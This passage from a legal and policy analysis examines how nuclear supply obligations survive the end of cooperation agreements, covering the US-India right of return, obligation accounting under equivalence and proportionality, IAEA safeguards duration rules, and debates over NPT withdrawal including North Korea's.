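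Neither this agreement nor India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA defines those measures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008), a chart comparing American and Indian statements, took them to mean that India might go back to using its own uninspected fuel in eight Indian-built reactors, which would in effect end inspections there. American officials told Congress that they could not judge the point until someone clarified it, but they insisted that the fuel assurances would not protect India from the consequences of another nuclear test.

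The negotiators listed the whole of Article 5.6(c), which preserved the undefined exception along with the permanent safeguards. Article 10 separately requires safeguards on American-supplied items for as long as India has them. But the paragraph that applies these safeguards to India begins by "taking into account" Article 5.6, so a determined Indian lawyer could try to argue that the exception applies there too.

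### The right to demand items back

A supplier's right of return covers the items it delivered and any plutonium made with them. Section 123(a) does not require this right in agreements with nuclear-weapon states, and the Russian agreement does not include it. In agreements with other states, negotiators can add to the two events that trigger the right under the statute. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the United Arab Emirates agreed that the United States may demand everything back if the UAE ever enriches uranium or reprocesses fuel on its territory.

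The Indian agreement names no triggers. Either side may demand its items back once cooperation has ceased, whatever the reason. Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, complained that India had conceded an "unfettered" right. Varadarajan (2007), writing on the same day, paid more attention to the protections that India had obtained, and they are considerable. If the United States wanted its fuel back, it would have to:

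1. give a year's written notice of termination, with reasons, and consult India about them;
2. cease cooperation, having decided that the talks cannot settle the matter;
3. send India a list of the items it wants, no later than the day the agreement ends;
4. consult again, giving special consideration to keeping India's reactors running;
5. agree with India on the quantities, the method of return and the compensation, and satisfy itself along with India that the transfer is safe;
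6. pay the market value of the items and the costs caused by their removal, before taking anything away.

The fifth step requires India's cooperation. The text requires the two governments to agree but provides no arbitrator if they don't, so India could delay for a long time without openly refusing. It could also argue that the costs of removal include replacing the electricity lost when a reactor is left without fuel.

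The two governments gave different accounts of how quickly cooperation could stop. American officials told Congress in 2008 that the United States could give notice and stop cooperation "at once". Anil Kakodkar, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". The text mostly supports the Americans, because it lets the party that wants to terminate decide whether talks have failed and sets no minimum length for them. But it does require talks, so "at once" is a slight overstatement.

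The deadline in the third step matters more for survival. Article 14 is not on the list of surviving provisions, so the United States cannot make a new demand after the agreement has ended. If India tested a weapon a week later, the United States could still hold it to the peaceful-use pledge on supplied material, but could not ask for the material back. The same would be true after an ordinary expiry, unless the United States had stopped cooperation and sent its list beforehand, perhaps without any complaint against India. A demand sent in time is probably safe, because Article 70 protects a right that a side has already acquired by using the treaty.

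The United States is not publicly known to have ever used the right of return under a 123 agreement. Critics can reasonably say that the right would not work. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it needs heavily shielded casks for transport and a site willing to receive it, and a reactor vessel that has run for years is even harder to move. A government that has just tested a bomb has already accepted a crisis with its supplier and has little reason to let a removal team in. It may also have separated and hidden the plutonium.

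Supporters can defend the right to reclaim material even if the material would never be returned. A state considering a test would know that refusing a valid demand would be a second breach, and that other suppliers might hesitate to sell to it. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* called the power to reclaim separated plutonium critical for another reason, which was that it helped protect the United States from the accusation of violating its own duties under the NPT.

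Deterrence is most plausible for fresh fuel, which the American officials expressly said they could ask for. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive and easy to ship, and a reactor operator would miss it. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that a supply cut-off would do India almost no harm if it had a lifetime reserve, but the United States could demand back any part of that reserve that came from the United States. The threat is much weaker for material that has been through a reactor. India's record does not show whether the threat deters testing, because its last nuclear test was in 1998, ten years before the agreement came into force.

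### Newer agreements and other suppliers

Some governments have made their agreements less likely to expire abruptly. The US agreement with the Philippines, in force since July 2024, requires talks on an extension to begin at least two years before its thirty-year term ends. The agreement covering Taiwan has had no end date since 2014. If the United States and South Africa let their extended agreement lapse, the United States would have to rely on whichever duties in the 1995 text survive.

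Other exporters often supply nuclear goods without a framework agreement. Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, reports that most of them apply the less restrictive guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, and that many set terms separately for each transfer. A supplier that sets terms this way has no general agreement that could expire, but it must ensure that the promise attached to each shipment lasts long enough.

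The newest American agreement awaiting entry into force is with Saudi Arabia. The two energy ministers signed it in July 2026 and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). President Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. On 3 December, AGSI wrote in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that it expected the thirty-year agreement to take effect later that month.

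The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes a main agreement, a separate bilateral safeguards agreement and two classified side letters. Section 123(a) requires continuing safeguards "as set forth in the agreement for cooperation", so whether it covers inspections under the bilateral safeguards agreement depends on how the main agreement refers to them. The IAEA's own inspections in Saudi Arabia do not depend on any of these documents. The Arms Control Association thinks the side letters probably contain details about uranium enrichment, but while the letters remain secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those terms would end with the main agreement.

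At least one limit may end much earlier. The agreement calls for a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. Davenport, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to enrich uranium at home after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner. The agreement would still have about twenty years left.

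## How obligations follow nuclear material through mixing, use and exchange

The survival clauses in the American agreements with Russia and India last as long as the buyer still has any of the supplied material, so both governments have to know which material that is. They cannot find out by examining it, because conversion and enrichment plants mix uranium from many mines. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese power company that buys Australian uranium, has it converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain.

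IAEA inspectors check how nuclear material is used and mostly ignore who supplied it. A supplier that adds its own conditions, such as a veto over reprocessing, needs separate accounts for the material that carries them, which is called obligated material.

### Codes and reports

Plant operators in the European Union keep these accounts under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). The European Commission issues obligation codes for material covered by Euratom's agreements with outside suppliers. Operators enter the right code beside the material in their accounting records, stock lists, monthly reports, and import and export notices, with quantities in grams.

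The code exists only in the records. Unless the supplier's agreement forbids it, the operator can physically mix material with different codes or none. A plant that handles uranium under several agreements can also ask to use "pool accounting", which means putting one code on everything in the pool and reporting each month how much of the total belongs under each supplier's code.

As a supplier, Australia tracks its material through the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). According to ASNO's *Appendix B*, partner governments send the office regular reports, shipping documents and requests for consent. ASNO checks these against its own calculations of how much uranium the plants should have lost or used and how much plutonium the reactors should have produced, and raises any discrepancy with the partner government. In 2023 it began developing a common reporting format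 with several partners because the existing process was labour-intensive and prone to human error.

Exports from one country should match receipts in the next, so a government that lied about a shipment would usually need a second government to lie as well. For material that never crosses a border, the supplier depends largely on the holder's figures. IAEA inspections can help show that uranium is missing, but they generally can't show whose it was.

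### Equivalence and proportionality

The accounts depend on two principles. Under equivalence, when obligated material loses its identity in a mixture, the operator designates an equal quantity of the same kind of material as obligated. Australian officials compared this to a bank in evidence quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality*: depositors expect their money back, but not the same notes and coins. The replacement has to be as good as the original, so a holder cannot put natural or depleted uranium in the place of enriched uranium. (Depleted uranium is what an enrichment plant has left over after removing much of the uranium-235.)

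Under proportionality, everything that comes out of a process, including by-products, waste and losses, carries obligations in the same proportion as what went in.

Suppose an operator mixes 60 kg of enriched uranium subject to supplier X's conditions with 40 kg of the same enrichment that carries no obligations, and makes reactor fuel from it. After a few years in the reactor, the fuel contains about 94 kg of uranium and 1 kg of plutonium, and most of the rest has split into lighter elements. Because X supplied 60 per cent of the original uranium, its conditions cover 56.4 kg of the remaining uranium and 0.6 kg of the plutonium. The other 0.4 kg of plutonium carries no obligations. If the operator later separates the plutonium, X's conditions can be applied to any 0.6 kg of it.

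The calculation is less obvious if the two batches differ in enrichment. If X's 60 kg was enriched to 5 per cent and the free 40 kg to 3 per cent, X supplied 60 per cent of the uranium but 71 per cent of the uranium-235, which undergoes most of the fission in the reactor. The plutonium forms from uranium-238, and X supplied just under 60 per cent of that. The word "proportion" alone does not establish which figure to use, so the agreement or its administrative arrangements should specify one.

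Now suppose that a second supplier, Y, had enriched all 100 kg in its own plant. The United States is one of the countries that attach conditions to uranium they enrich for others, so Australian uranium enriched there carries both countries' obligations. In the example, with equal enrichment again, Y's conditions would cover everything:

| | Total | Owed to X | Owed to Y | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
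| Fresh uranium, Y not involved | 100 kg | 60 kg | None | 40 kg |
| Plutonium, Y not involved | 1 kg | 0.6 kg | None | 0.4 kg |
| Fresh uranium, all enriched by Y | 100 kg | 60 kg | 100 kg | None |
| Plutonium, all enriched by Y | 1 kg | 0.6 kg | 1 kg | None |

Together, X and Y would record 1.6 kg of obligated plutonium, although only 1 kg exists. Adding up different suppliers' totals therefore overestimates the amount of material. DFAT described double obligations as common, with a significant proportion of Australian-obligated material also US-obligated.

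If both suppliers have a veto over reprocessing, the operator needs consent from both to reprocess the 0.6 kg. Double obligations also give some protection against expiry. If X's agreement ended and its conditions lapsed, Y's conditions would still apply to the whole kilogram, although Y could relax them without asking X.

Obligations can also outlast a change of owner. A May 2025 notice in the US government's official journal (Federal Register, 2025) described a plan to send spent fuel from an Australian research reactor to France for reprocessing. The fuel contained 4,000.63 grams of US-obligated plutonium, a figure that must be largely calculated, since the plutonium was still inside the fuel. The French company Orano would take ownership of any plutonium it recovered. The plutonium would then go into fuel for civilian power stations in France or elsewhere in the EU, or be kept until someone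 disposed of it on terms acceptable to the United States.

### Exchanging obligations

Because similar material is interchangeable in the accounts, two holders can swap obligations without moving anything. Suppose a German fuel factory has ten tonnes of enriched uranium subject to country X's conditions and wants to sell fuel to a country that has no agreement with X. A Swedish factory has ten tonnes of identical uranium with no obligations. If the two factories swap obligations, the German factory can sell its fuel free of X's conditions, and those conditions apply to the ten tonnes in Sweden instead.

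In the EU, both quantities in an exchange must meet the criteria in the supplier's agreement, which can cover weight, category, isotopic composition, physical and chemical form, and whether the material is fresh or has been in a reactor. The operator needs the European Commission's authorisation and must submit a detailed justification and state how the material will be used after the exchange. The Commission may also set conditions. The request form allows for exchanges with plants outside the EU. Australian officials added a more general rule that nobody may use equivalence to get around the safeguards that keep Australian-obligated material in peaceful use.

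Some critics object that the original atoms could end up in a bomb. In the German example, X's uranium would physically go to a country that X had never agreed to supply, and within a nuclear-weapon state, uranium from a shared processing plant could go to the military. DFAT replied that atoms cannot be identified by country, and that the aim is to ensure Australian-obligated material adds nothing to the quantity or quality of military material. If a mixed stream contains 60 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium and 40 tonnes of the country's own, and the military takes 40 tonnes, it gains nothing from Australia, provided the other 60 tonnes are just as good and stay in civilian use.

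I think that reply works against the complaint about atoms, but there is a better complaint.

A country that mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and needs 450 for its power stations has 50 left for weapons. If it imports 450 tonnes for the power stations, it can use all 500 of its own for weapons, and the accounts will still balance.

In 2001 DFAT could answer that the nuclear-weapon states eligible for Australian uranium had stopped producing material for weapons. It cannot say the same of India, which is still producing it. Australia's agreement with India came into force in 2015, and in July 2026 the two governments signed the administrative arrangement needed for exports, according to Power Line's *India and Australia finalise arrangements for Australian uranium exports to India* (2026). The arrangement includes accounting and reporting procedures. *Mapping Australia in India’s Broader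 Uranium Strategy*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, notes that Indian buyers still have to sign contracts with Australian mining companies.

ASNO's *Australia’s Uranium Export policy* gives the official assurance that exported uranium "cannot benefit the development of nuclear weapons". Precise accounts can support the narrower claim that India does not use the Australian share in weapons, but they cannot rule out an indirect benefit. That benefit may be small, because India can also import uranium from other countries.

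The accounts matter most where there are no international inspectors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the plutonium that governments declared as civilian at about 379 tonnes, of which only about 146 tonnes were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. Various promises against military use cover the rest, but outsiders can do little to check whether the holders keep them.

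### Equipment and technology

A supplier can also acquire rights over material it never sold. The American safeguards condition, for instance, covers plutonium made in equipment that the United States supplied. If supplier Z had built the reactor in the example on those terms, its conditions would cover the whole kilogram of plutonium, including the 0.4 kg made from uranium that carried no obligations.

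The EU's 2025 regulation covers only nuclear material, so operators cannot use obligation codes to track the reactor itself. Governments have to list equipment separately. Some substances that are not nuclear material, such as heavy water, are easy to weigh and record. At the end of 2023, Australia held 10,655 kilograms of heavy water and deuterium under obligations to other countries.

Technology is harder to record than material because it can't be weighed, so the accounting has to start with a plant. Once both governments accept that a plant uses controlled technology, they can apply the conditions to the material it makes. But they may disagree about whether the plant uses that technology, or the agreement may not cover copying at all, as Canada found at Madras. A derived AI model presents a similar problem. The conditions normally don't apply when engineers use general skills they learned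 from a supplier in a different kind of plant.

Obligations on nuclear material do not stop after a fixed number of generations. If the operator recycles X's 0.6 kg of plutonium into new fuel, the plutonium in the spent fuel from that second use will carry a share of X's conditions, and so on. The conditions do not apply to the electricity the fuel produces.

The EU regulation allows safeguards to end for material that an operator has irrevocably discharged into the environment, for irrecoverable material in products such as alloys and ceramics, and for very low concentrations in waste. Except for planned discharges, the operator must first request this and give reasons. Operators may also leave obligation codes out of their records for material already declared as waste, including waste set in glass or concrete. The supplier's agreement determines whether its rights have ended at that point.

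### What Australia's accounts record

ASNO publishes the quantities of Australian-obligated material overseas. Its figures for 31 December 2023 were:

| Material | Tonnes of uranium or plutonium |
|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 21,547 |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 232 |
| Separated plutonium | 11.1 as printed, probably 1.1 |
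| Total | 238,741 |

The printed rows add up to ten tonnes more than the printed total, and the difference disappears if the separated plutonium is 1.1 tonnes.

About 63 per cent of the total is depleted uranium, which has little commercial value. Australia has a reason to keep counting it because its agreements forbid military uses, including depleted-uranium ammunition. Australia also has rights over more than 230 tonnes of plutonium that it did not export, because the plutonium formed in foreign reactors from Australian-obligated uranium.

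Stopping supply does not remove old material from the accounts. Australia has banned transfers of its uranium to Russia since 2014, according to ASNO's *Output 1.3*, but Russia was still listed among the countries holding Australian-obligated depleted uranium at the end of 2023. Because Australia halted trade without ending the agreement, this case does not show what would happen if the agreement ended.

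Until the end of 2020, Australia's agreement with Euratom covered Australian-obligated material in Britain. A new agreement between Australia and Britain replaced it for Britain on 1 January 2021. Britain still held the material under Australian conditions, but Australia changed how it counted the material. According to ASNO's *Output 1.3*, the office began tracking transfers between Britain and the remaining Euratom members, which it had previously treated as internal movements. Britain now has its own entries in the accounts, including 675 tonnes of uranium that arrived for enrichment in 2023.

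If an agreement ends without a replacement, an old code can show which material the agreement covered, but not whether the holder still owes anything. That depends on a survival clause or one of the other legal routes. Even with a survival clause, the EU regulation leaves some room to argue about whether an operator must keep the code. Article 19 requires codes for obligations in an agreement that Euratom has "concluded", which would include one that has since expired. Article 38 requires operators and officials to apply the rules in conformity with agreements "in force", and an operator that wanted to drop a code could cite those words. The European Commission issues the codes, so its view would probably prevail.

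The supplier also needs to keep receiving the figures. EU operators must normally keep their records for as long as they have the material and for at least five years afterwards, but they send their reports to the European Commission, not to the foreign supplier. If a survival clause preserved the peaceful-use pledge without the duty to report, the supplier would have to start from the last report it received and guess at each later mixture, exchange and reactor cycle. After a decade or two, it might still have a valid claim to some of the plutonium in a store but be unable to show how much.

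## International inspections after a safeguards agreement or the NPT stops binding

If a supplier's partner stops sending reports, IAEA inspectors may still be counting the plutonium. That depends on the safeguards agreement between the agency and the country that has the material, and the two main types of agreement end under different conditions. India's 1994 agreement for Tarapur has no end date, while Japan's comprehensive agreement would end if Japan left the NPT, which it could do on three months' notice.

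### Agreements tied to particular items

Item-specific agreements draw on standard terms called INFCIRC/66. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved them in 1965 and extended them in 1966 and 1968. They bind a state only if the state and the agency write them into an agreement. Under the 1968 version, *The Agency's Safeguards System*, inspectors track supplied material, material made or used in a safeguarded reactor, and anything made from other safeguarded material.

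The terms are stricter about mixtures than the proportional rule that suppliers use. If safeguarded material provides at least 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes in a reactor, all the plutonium made from the mixture is subject to inspection. Below 30 per cent, only a proportional share is. In the earlier example, supplier X provided 60 of the 100 kg of uranium, so X's own conditions covered 0.6 kg of the plutonium. If X's uranium was the safeguarded part, the whole kilogram would be subject to IAEA inspection.

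They are much weaker on duration. Under paragraph 16, it is "desirable" but not required that agreements continue safeguards on produced material, such as plutonium. Paragraph 26 lists the agreement's expiry among the events that end safeguards. A state could therefore run a reactor under inspection for ten years, then keep the plutonium from those years in its storage ponds without inspections. The 1971 Tarapur agreement had this weakness.

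In August 1973 the agency's Director General sent the Board a memorandum, GOV/1621, after many members had asked for more uniform rules on how these agreements end. It recommended two rules for new agreements that cover items supplied by another state:

1. The agreement should last as long as the recipient actually uses the supplied items.
2. If the agreement ends, the parties' rights and duties should continue for supplied nuclear material, and for plutonium and other special fissionable material made with any of the supplied items, until the agency has ended safeguards on that material.

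The agency has written agreements this way since 1974. If a country imports a reactor, runs it for forty years and scraps it, the plutonium in the spent fuel stays under safeguards. If the country recycles that plutonium in a reactor it built itself, the new plutonium also comes under safeguards, as does any later generation. The duty ends only when the agency finds that the material is used up, too diluted to matter or practicably irrecoverable, or on other recognised grounds, such as the material's return to its supplier. The country can also free a batch from safeguards by substituting an equal amount of the same element, of similar quality, that was not already under safeguards.

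Paragraph 26 still includes expiry of the agreement among the ways safeguards end. This would be circular if the agreement itself continued until safeguards ended. The sensible reading is that an agreement on the new pattern has no fixed expiry date, so safeguards under it cannot end that way.

GOV/1621 did not change agreements already in force, so India's inspections could still come up for renewal in 1993. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has since made the memorandum part of its export guidelines. These normally require a buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Where that requirement does not apply, as with some older contracts, members should supply only if the IAEA safeguards meet the GOV/1621 standard on duration and coverage. The guidelines are political commitments, not a treaty, so a member that ignores them does not breach a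 legal duty to the others.

The agency also had to decide what the surviving promise meant. Early item-specific agreements ruled out only use that would "further any military purpose", and India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. Engineers were then considering nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. In 1974 the agency interpreted the promise as ruling out every nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose, because a device built to dig a canal could also destroy a city. A state with an older agreement could have disputed that interpretation. Later agreements, such as the 1994 one for Tarapur, avoid this dispute by naming nuclear explosives separately.

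### Agreements tied to membership of the NPT

Comprehensive agreements follow a different model, INFCIRC/153, which the Board approved in 1971, two years before GOV/1621. Under it, the agreement remains in force as long as the state is a party to the NPT. The model's rules for releasing material that is used up, irrecoverable or transferred abroad apply only while the agreement is in force. It has no rule that keeps safeguards on plutonium, or on anything else, after the state leaves the treaty.

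| | Item-specific, older terms | Item-specific, GOV/1621 pattern | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors cover | Listed items and material made with them | Listed items and material made with them | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| When the duties end | Often on a fixed date or with the supply treaty | When the agency has released the last item | When the state leaves the NPT |
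| Plutonium left at that point | Free of inspection | None should be left | Free of inspection unless another agreement covers it |
| What the state promises | No military purpose | No weapons, other nuclear explosives or military purpose | No weapons or other nuclear explosives |

Oddly, India has promised more durable inspections at Tarapur than any ordinary NPT member has promised for its whole nuclear industry, although comprehensive agreements cover much more while they last and almost every state has one. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 had some excuse, because they were writing for a treaty they hoped nobody would leave, and the alternative was to ask states for permanent inspections when the treaty itself allowed them to withdraw. But the agency kept using the same duration clause after 1974, when it had a better one available.

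The Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried to fill the gap through its export conditions. Before supplying a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, its members should obtain a formal assurance that if the agreement ends, the buyer will accept a new one covering the supplied items and anything derived from them. This is better than nothing, but the buyer is only promising to sign an agreement later. A government that had just left the NPT would still have to negotiate that agreement with the IAEA, much as India did in 1993, and it would have far more reason to refuse than India had.

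### Older agreements that may revive

Many states had item-specific agreements before they joined the NPT. A comprehensive agreement can suspend safeguards under these earlier agreements "while the Agreement is in force", to avoid two sets of inspections on the same reactor. If the comprehensive agreement ends, the suspension ends too, and the older inspections should resume.

Whether the older safeguards revive depends on the text of the older agreement. The clause suspends only the application of safeguards under that agreement, so a fixed term presumably keeps running. Suppose a state accepted thirty years of inspections in 1970, joined the NPT in 1975 and left in 2026. The older safeguards would not revive, because the older agreement would have expired in 2000. Safeguards under an agreement that follows GOV/1621 would revive if the state still had the supplied reactor or plutonium made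 in it.

Inspectors would then have to work out which plutonium that was. Under the comprehensive agreement they had no need to distinguish it from the rest, and INFCIRC/66 requires records to be kept for only two years. A supplier could help if it had tracked its own material with obligation codes. Without the supplier's records, the agency would have a sound legal right to safeguard part of the stockpile but would not know which part.

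The IAEA sometimes helps a state obtain a reactor or fuel under a project agreement, in which the state promises not to use the items for any military purpose. The model comprehensive safeguards agreement suspends the older inspections but expressly keeps this promise in effect, so the promise does not need reviving if the comprehensive agreement ends. Iran has a 1967 project agreement for the Tehran Research Reactor. If Iran left the NPT, it could not easily argue that its promise about that reactor had ended with a safeguards agreement concluded several years later.

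### Does anything else survive withdrawal?

Lawyers disagree about material that no older agreement covers. Antonio Perez argued in 1994 that the IAEA's right to apply safeguards survives a state's withdrawal from the NPT. In 2009 John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, took a similar view of at least some of the duties. Dieter Fleck, a German international lawyer, is associated with a more demanding claim (2012), that a departing state must dismantle or return what it received as a member. Joyner's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012) rejects all three positions and argues for a "clean break". No court has decided the matter.

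To get from membership to continuing inspections, a lawyer on the survival side needs four premises:

1. The state accepted safeguards on its nuclear material while it was a member.
2. By doing so, it took on an obligation attached to that material, as well as a general duty to cooperate with inspectors.
3. Article 70 preserves obligations of that kind after withdrawal.
4. Nothing in the NPT or the safeguards agreement displaces Article 70.

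It would follow that material in the country on the day of withdrawal stays under safeguards. Safeguards would also cover anything new the state made using that material, but not uranium it mined and enriched after withdrawing.

Nobody disputes the first premise, but the second is harder to defend. The comprehensive model gives it some support, because full safeguards begin at a definite moment, when uranium becomes pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, or when such material enters the country. A lawyer could argue that the obligation attaches then. But the duty to accept safeguards on all peaceful material is in the NPT and the safeguards agreement from the start, so it looks like the kind of duty that Lachs, Tunkin and Ago wanted to lapse.

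Carlson defended the third premise by writing that withdrawal "does not absolve a party from performing any obligations that accrued" before it withdrew. Joyner calls this an incorrect statement of the law because Article 70 begins by releasing the state from further performance. His criticism is too harsh, because Carlson's sentence fairly paraphrases the other half of the article. Their real disagreement is over whether next year's inspection has "accrued" this year, which returns the argument to the second premise.

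Joyner answers the fourth premise mainly with the duration clause, under which the safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state is in the NPT, so the duties in it end when the state leaves. He adds that a state can be responsible only for breaking a duty that bound it at the time, and that after withdrawal no such duty exists. The duration clause proves less than he thinks. Every treaty that expires has some rule about when it expires, and Article 70 governs what happens next. If a duration clause were enough to displace Article 70, the article would have nothing left to preserve. His second point assumes that the duty no longer binds, which is the question in dispute.

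He could have made a better argument from the IAEA's practice. Since 1974 the agency has had standard language for keeping safeguards on material after an agreement ends, which it uses in item-specific agreements but has left out of comprehensive ones. A judge could reasonably conclude that states joining the NPT never agreed to inspections after they left.

Joyner therefore has the better case on routine inspections. Inspectors also need, in practice, visas, immunities, agreed procedures and an operator who gives them access, all of which come from the agreement that has just ended. A general rule about the consequences of termination is unlikely to preserve all these arrangements without mentioning them.

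The argument for survival is much stronger for duties that were already overdue. If a state had to report a loss of uranium in March, failed to do so, and left the NPT in June, it still owes the report, like the unpaid bill in the earlier example of the 100 tonnes. The state might cite *Rainbow Warrior* to argue that only a remedy for the breach survives, but that case concerned a duty with a fixed period that had run out, whereas a single report due on a particular day is closer to a debt.

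#### The right to keep what it received

Joyner also uses Article 70 to argue against requiring a state to return reactors or fuel it obtained through its NPT membership. In his view, the state's rights to them were created through the execution of the treaty and so survive its end. The law of treaties would therefore protect the state's right to keep them.

Joyner is right that Article 70 creates no general duty to return anything, since a completed sale stands. His reading is less convincing as a reason for freeing the equipment from its conditions. Suppliers deliver reactors under contracts and cooperation agreements that are separate from the NPT and usually set conditions. A buyer that relies on such a delivery for its title will have trouble ignoring the conditions that came with it. Joyner accepts that duties in these agreements "continue according to their terms".

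The two sides therefore disagree much less than their language suggests. For imported items, both would look first at the supplier's agreement. They differ mainly over material that the state made itself or bought without lasting conditions, which is usually what worries other governments most.

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention applies to the NPT and the safeguards agreement only as customary law, because the NPT is older than the Convention and the safeguards agreement is with an international organisation. All the participants nevertheless treat the article as if it applied directly. Its customary status probably makes no difference to the main rule, which governments widely accept, but it makes it harder to base a detailed scheme of surviving inspections on the exact wording of one paragraph.

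### What governments have said about withdrawal

Governments that want to discourage withdrawal have been more cautious than the academics who argue that obligations survive it. In 2022 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve governments including Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, submitted *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* to an NPT conference. The paper accepts that a state which has properly withdrawn "is no longer bound by the provisions of the Treaty". The state remains responsible for earlier violations, and its other agreements continue. The paper proposes that material, equipment and technical information acquired before withdrawal "should remain under safeguards".

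The paper says "should" and does not claim that the law already requires this. It also encourages exporters to demand a right of return if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement or withdraws from it, or if the IAEA's Board finds the buyer in non-compliance. The non-compliance trigger would usefully add to the two in American law, because it would let the supplier act while the buyer was still in the treaty. But exporters would need to put it in their own agreements and could not impose it on sales already made.

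The UN Security Council had taken much the same position in Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it leaves. It encouraged exporters to obtain the same right to demand the return of supplied items. It also urged them to require that, if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement, safeguards would continue on those items and on plutonium and similar material made with them.

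The resolution imposes no such duty on buyers. Its recommendation to exporters also fits better with Joyner's view than with Perez's, since exporters would hardly need to negotiate for continuing safeguards if the law already supplied them. (A defender of survival could answer that careful lawyers often write down what they believe the law already says, as Waldock did in 1966.)

Joyner thinks that even responsibility for past violations, the point on which there is agreement, would achieve little. He argues that breaking a safeguards agreement does not necessarily breach the NPT, and asks which states would count as injured and what they could claim. His argument about breach is doubtful, because Article III of the NPT obliges members to accept safeguards, and a state that blocks inspections is hard to describe as accepting them. But his question about remedies is a good one. Money would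 not help much, and an order to resume inspections would face the same problem as New Zealand's request in *Rainbow Warrior*.

The first draft of the final document for the NPT review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, had two paragraphs on withdrawal. Canada, Japan and Cameroon supported them in one session, according to the United Nations transcript *Main Committee III* (2026). Japan said the paragraphs dealt with responsibility for violations before withdrawal, and argued that a notice to leave could not "acquit" a state that had acquired nuclear capabilities illicitly.

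The conference adopted nothing on the subject. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus and did not put the final draft to a decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason for the lack of consensus was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

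Read literally, the word "never" in that sentence would have described a ban with no exit. The NPT forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons only while Iran is a party, and it lets parties leave. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, shows that the president introduced the wording only in the third revision, a day before the conference ended, replacing softer text about a diplomatic solution. A conference document could not have amended the treaty, but other governments would certainly have cited the wording if Iran ever gave notice of withdrawal.

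### North Korea since 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and brought its comprehensive safeguards agreement into force in 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear centre and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty effective the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice.

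Yongbyon then held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. They are a good test of the four premises, because North Korea had made the plutonium while it was a member and the IAEA had watched the rods for eight years, until days before the announcement. If Perez was right, safeguards still applied to the rods. On Joyner's view, North Korea was free to reprocess them once its withdrawal took effect. It reprocessed them in 2003. No supplier could claim rights over the rods either, because North Korea had built the reactor itself and fuelled it with its own uranium.

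Other governments mostly avoided the choice by denying that North Korea had left. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the 2026 conference, notes that other members do not recognise the exit as valid under the treaty's withdrawal article. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* still gives the number of parties as 191, which includes North Korea. If those governments are right, the 1992 safeguards agreement has been in force all along and North Korea has been violating it for more than two decades. Nobody can enforce the agreement, but North Korea's obligations under it would be ordinary treaty obligations rather than ones that survived its withdrawal.

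The objection to North Korea's one-day notice is strong, since a state that suspends its notice and then stays in the treaty for nearly ten years can hardly count the days that ran before the suspension. But the objection may change the withdrawal date by only three months, because the January 2003 announcement, if it counts as a fresh notice, took effect that April. To hold that North Korea is still a member, governments have to identify a more lasting defect in the announcement, and they have never agreed on one. Joyner treats the withdrawal as effective and describes it as the only one so far.

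After North Korea's second nuclear test, in 2009, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1874, which demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT. In a separate paragraph, the Council decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and act in accordance with the duties that apply to NPT parties and with the terms of its safeguards agreement. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, so this one created new duties with the same content as the old ones, and they bind North Korea whether or not it left the treaty.

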